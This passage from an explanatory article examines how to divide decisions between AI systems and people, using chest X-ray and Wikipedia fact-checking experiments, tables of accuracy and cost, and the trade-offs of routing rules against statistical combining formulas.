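Another approach is to have people combine evidence less often, because they do it badly. Agarwal and colleagues worked out a rule for chest X-rays that uses only the AI's prediction to decide whether each case goes to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction.

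For each level of AI prediction, they estimated how costly the mistakes of each option were, counting a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. They added $10 per patient for a radiologist's time and nothing for the AI's. The rule then picks the option with the lowest total. These made-up costs per patient show how it works:

| AI's prediction | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
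|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | $20 | $40 + $10 | $30 + $10 |
| Around 40% | $200 | $120 + $10 | $140 + $10 |

In the first row, the AI's prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI does even better alone. In the second, the radiologist is better than the AI but gets worse after seeing its prediction. Assisted reading is not the best option in either row, and the real data followed this pattern. Assistance also saved no time, so an assisted reading cost as much as an unaided one.

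For airspace opacity, radiologists working alone took 2.8 minutes per patient, and their mistakes were as harmful as 12.4 missed findings per 100 cases. The version of the rule that minimized mistakes reduced this harm and saved about half of the radiologists' time, worth $4.90 per patient. It also made fewer serious mistakes than the AI alone, because radiologists did better than the AI when the AI was uncertain.

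The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed finding. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. However high the cost, radiologists should see at most 51% of cases, and they should see most of those without the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their other evidence perfectly, the best division would send many more cases to radiologists who see the prediction. Even then, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone if a missed finding cost $10,000, because a radiologist would reach the same decision in those cases.

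These results were calculated from existing readings, and nobody has yet worked under the rule. The rule also handles only one finding at a time. It saves little work if the AI can rule out fluid in the lung but a radiologist still has to check the same image for a fracture. Radiologists who knew that the AI had dealt with the clear cases might also read the remaining ones differently.

### Testing a rule when people respond to it

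Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky designed their Wikipedia experiment to deal with that last problem. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each while seeing GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true. This showed how accurate people were at each probability level. When the probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, whereas GPT-4o's estimate alone was no better than a guess.

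The researchers then assumed that people's accuracy depends on the probability they are told and not on how the system selects cases or words its messages. Under this assumption, the first-stage data are enough to find the best rule without trying every alternative. Under that rule, the AI decides alone when it puts the chance that a statement is true below 33% or above 69%, and people decide the rest.

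About 2,000 new participants tried this rule and several others in the second stage. The figures for the AI alone and for the formula are calculations:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People shown the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people shown its probability | 74.9% |
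| Formula combining people's and AI's probabilities | 75.3% |

People who saw the AI's probability on every statement did better than unaided people but worse than the AI. Dividing the statements between people and the AI did 1.6 points better than the AI alone and cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them made no detectable difference, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing whether a person or the AI judged each statement.

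The first-stage data predicted the accuracy of every arrangement to within 1.6 points. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. A forecast that left out how people respond to the AI's message would have been much less accurate. On statements the AI rated as probably false, people were right 61% of the time without its help and 73% of the time when they saw a message giving such statements a 24% chance of being true.

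Such rules add less accuracy when the AI is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, scored 86.4% on these statements when it could search the web. The researchers calculate that the best rule would leave 14% of statements to people and add only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. Showing people the AI's probability on every statement would lower accuracy to 83%. The model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

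### Combining the two judgments by formula

A statistical formula can also combine the person's judgment with the AI's. Each gives a probability, and the formula uses past cases to estimate how often the answer is "yes" when the two give those numbers. It can weight each source by its track record and allow for overlap between them, which people find hard.

In the Wikipedia experiment, a formula applied to people's own reports and the AI's probabilities would have removed 7.7% of the errors people made when they saw the AI's probability and decided for themselves. The formula's accuracy, 75.3%, is also an estimate of the optimal combination's accuracy, which puts the attainable gain over the AI alone at only 2.0 points. A rule that divided the cases obtained 1.6 of these points, or 80%. By the best-of-both standard, the available gain was about 18 points if people and GPT-4o made independent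 errors, and the same rule captured only 9% of it.

The formula's advantage of 0.4 points over dividing the cases is too small to distinguish from chance. The formula also requires a person to judge every case, which loses the time that dividing them would save. It needs many past cases with known answers, and someone has to refit it whenever the AI changes.

People may also stop reporting what they believe. Suppose a formula averages the doctor's and the AI's estimates of the chance of disease and recommends a test if the average is above 50%. If the doctor's estimate is 70% and the AI's is 20%, the average is 45%. A doctor who knows the AI's estimate can report 90% instead, which raises the average to 55% and gets the test. If many doctors do this, weights learned from honest reports no longer fit. Partly for this reason, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did not include systems that combine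 human and AI estimates by formula in their experiment.

Finally, a formula takes the decision away from the person. Where a doctor or judge is accountable for the decision, an institution can show them the formula's result as advice, but they then have to decide how much weight to give it, which is the problem the formula was meant to solve.

### Which remedies raise RAIR, and which raise RSR?

Most of these experiments did not ask for an answer before the advice, so they don't yield exact values of RAIR and RSR. The closest substitutes are people's accuracy where the AI was right and where it was wrong:

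| Remedy | Tested by | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Better than both members alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the AI's answer | Bansal and colleagues | Higher | Lower in two of three tasks | Yes, but no more than with confidence alone |
| GPT-5's written explanations | Cohen and colleagues | Higher | Higher | Better than the AI; people alone not measured |
| Comparing the person's and AI's chances | Ma and colleagues | About the same | Higher | Yes |
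| AI decides when its probability clearly favours one answer (visual puzzles) | Cohen and colleagues | Higher | Slightly lower | Yes |

Informative confidence improves both RAIR and RSR. If people and AI made independent errors in the dot experiment, and people always chose one of the two answers, the group with the best 66%-accurate AI must have had a RAIR of at least 81% and an RSR of at least 67% to reach 78% accuracy. Showing people the AI's two best answers, as Xu and colleagues did, mainly raised accuracy where the AI was right. Making everyone think first tends to protect RSR but lower RAIR.

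Dividing the cases between people and the AI also gains some right answers and loses others, but the designer can limit the AI's share to cases where the gains outweigh the losses. On the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues took the answers of people who had seen the AI's probabilities and replaced them with the AI's own wherever it gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second. The share of the AI's right answers that appeared in the final decisions rose from 76% to 95%, while the share of its errors that people corrected fell from 37.5% to 31%. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%, against 60% for the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues worked out this rule after the experiment, so it still needs to be tested on new puzzles.
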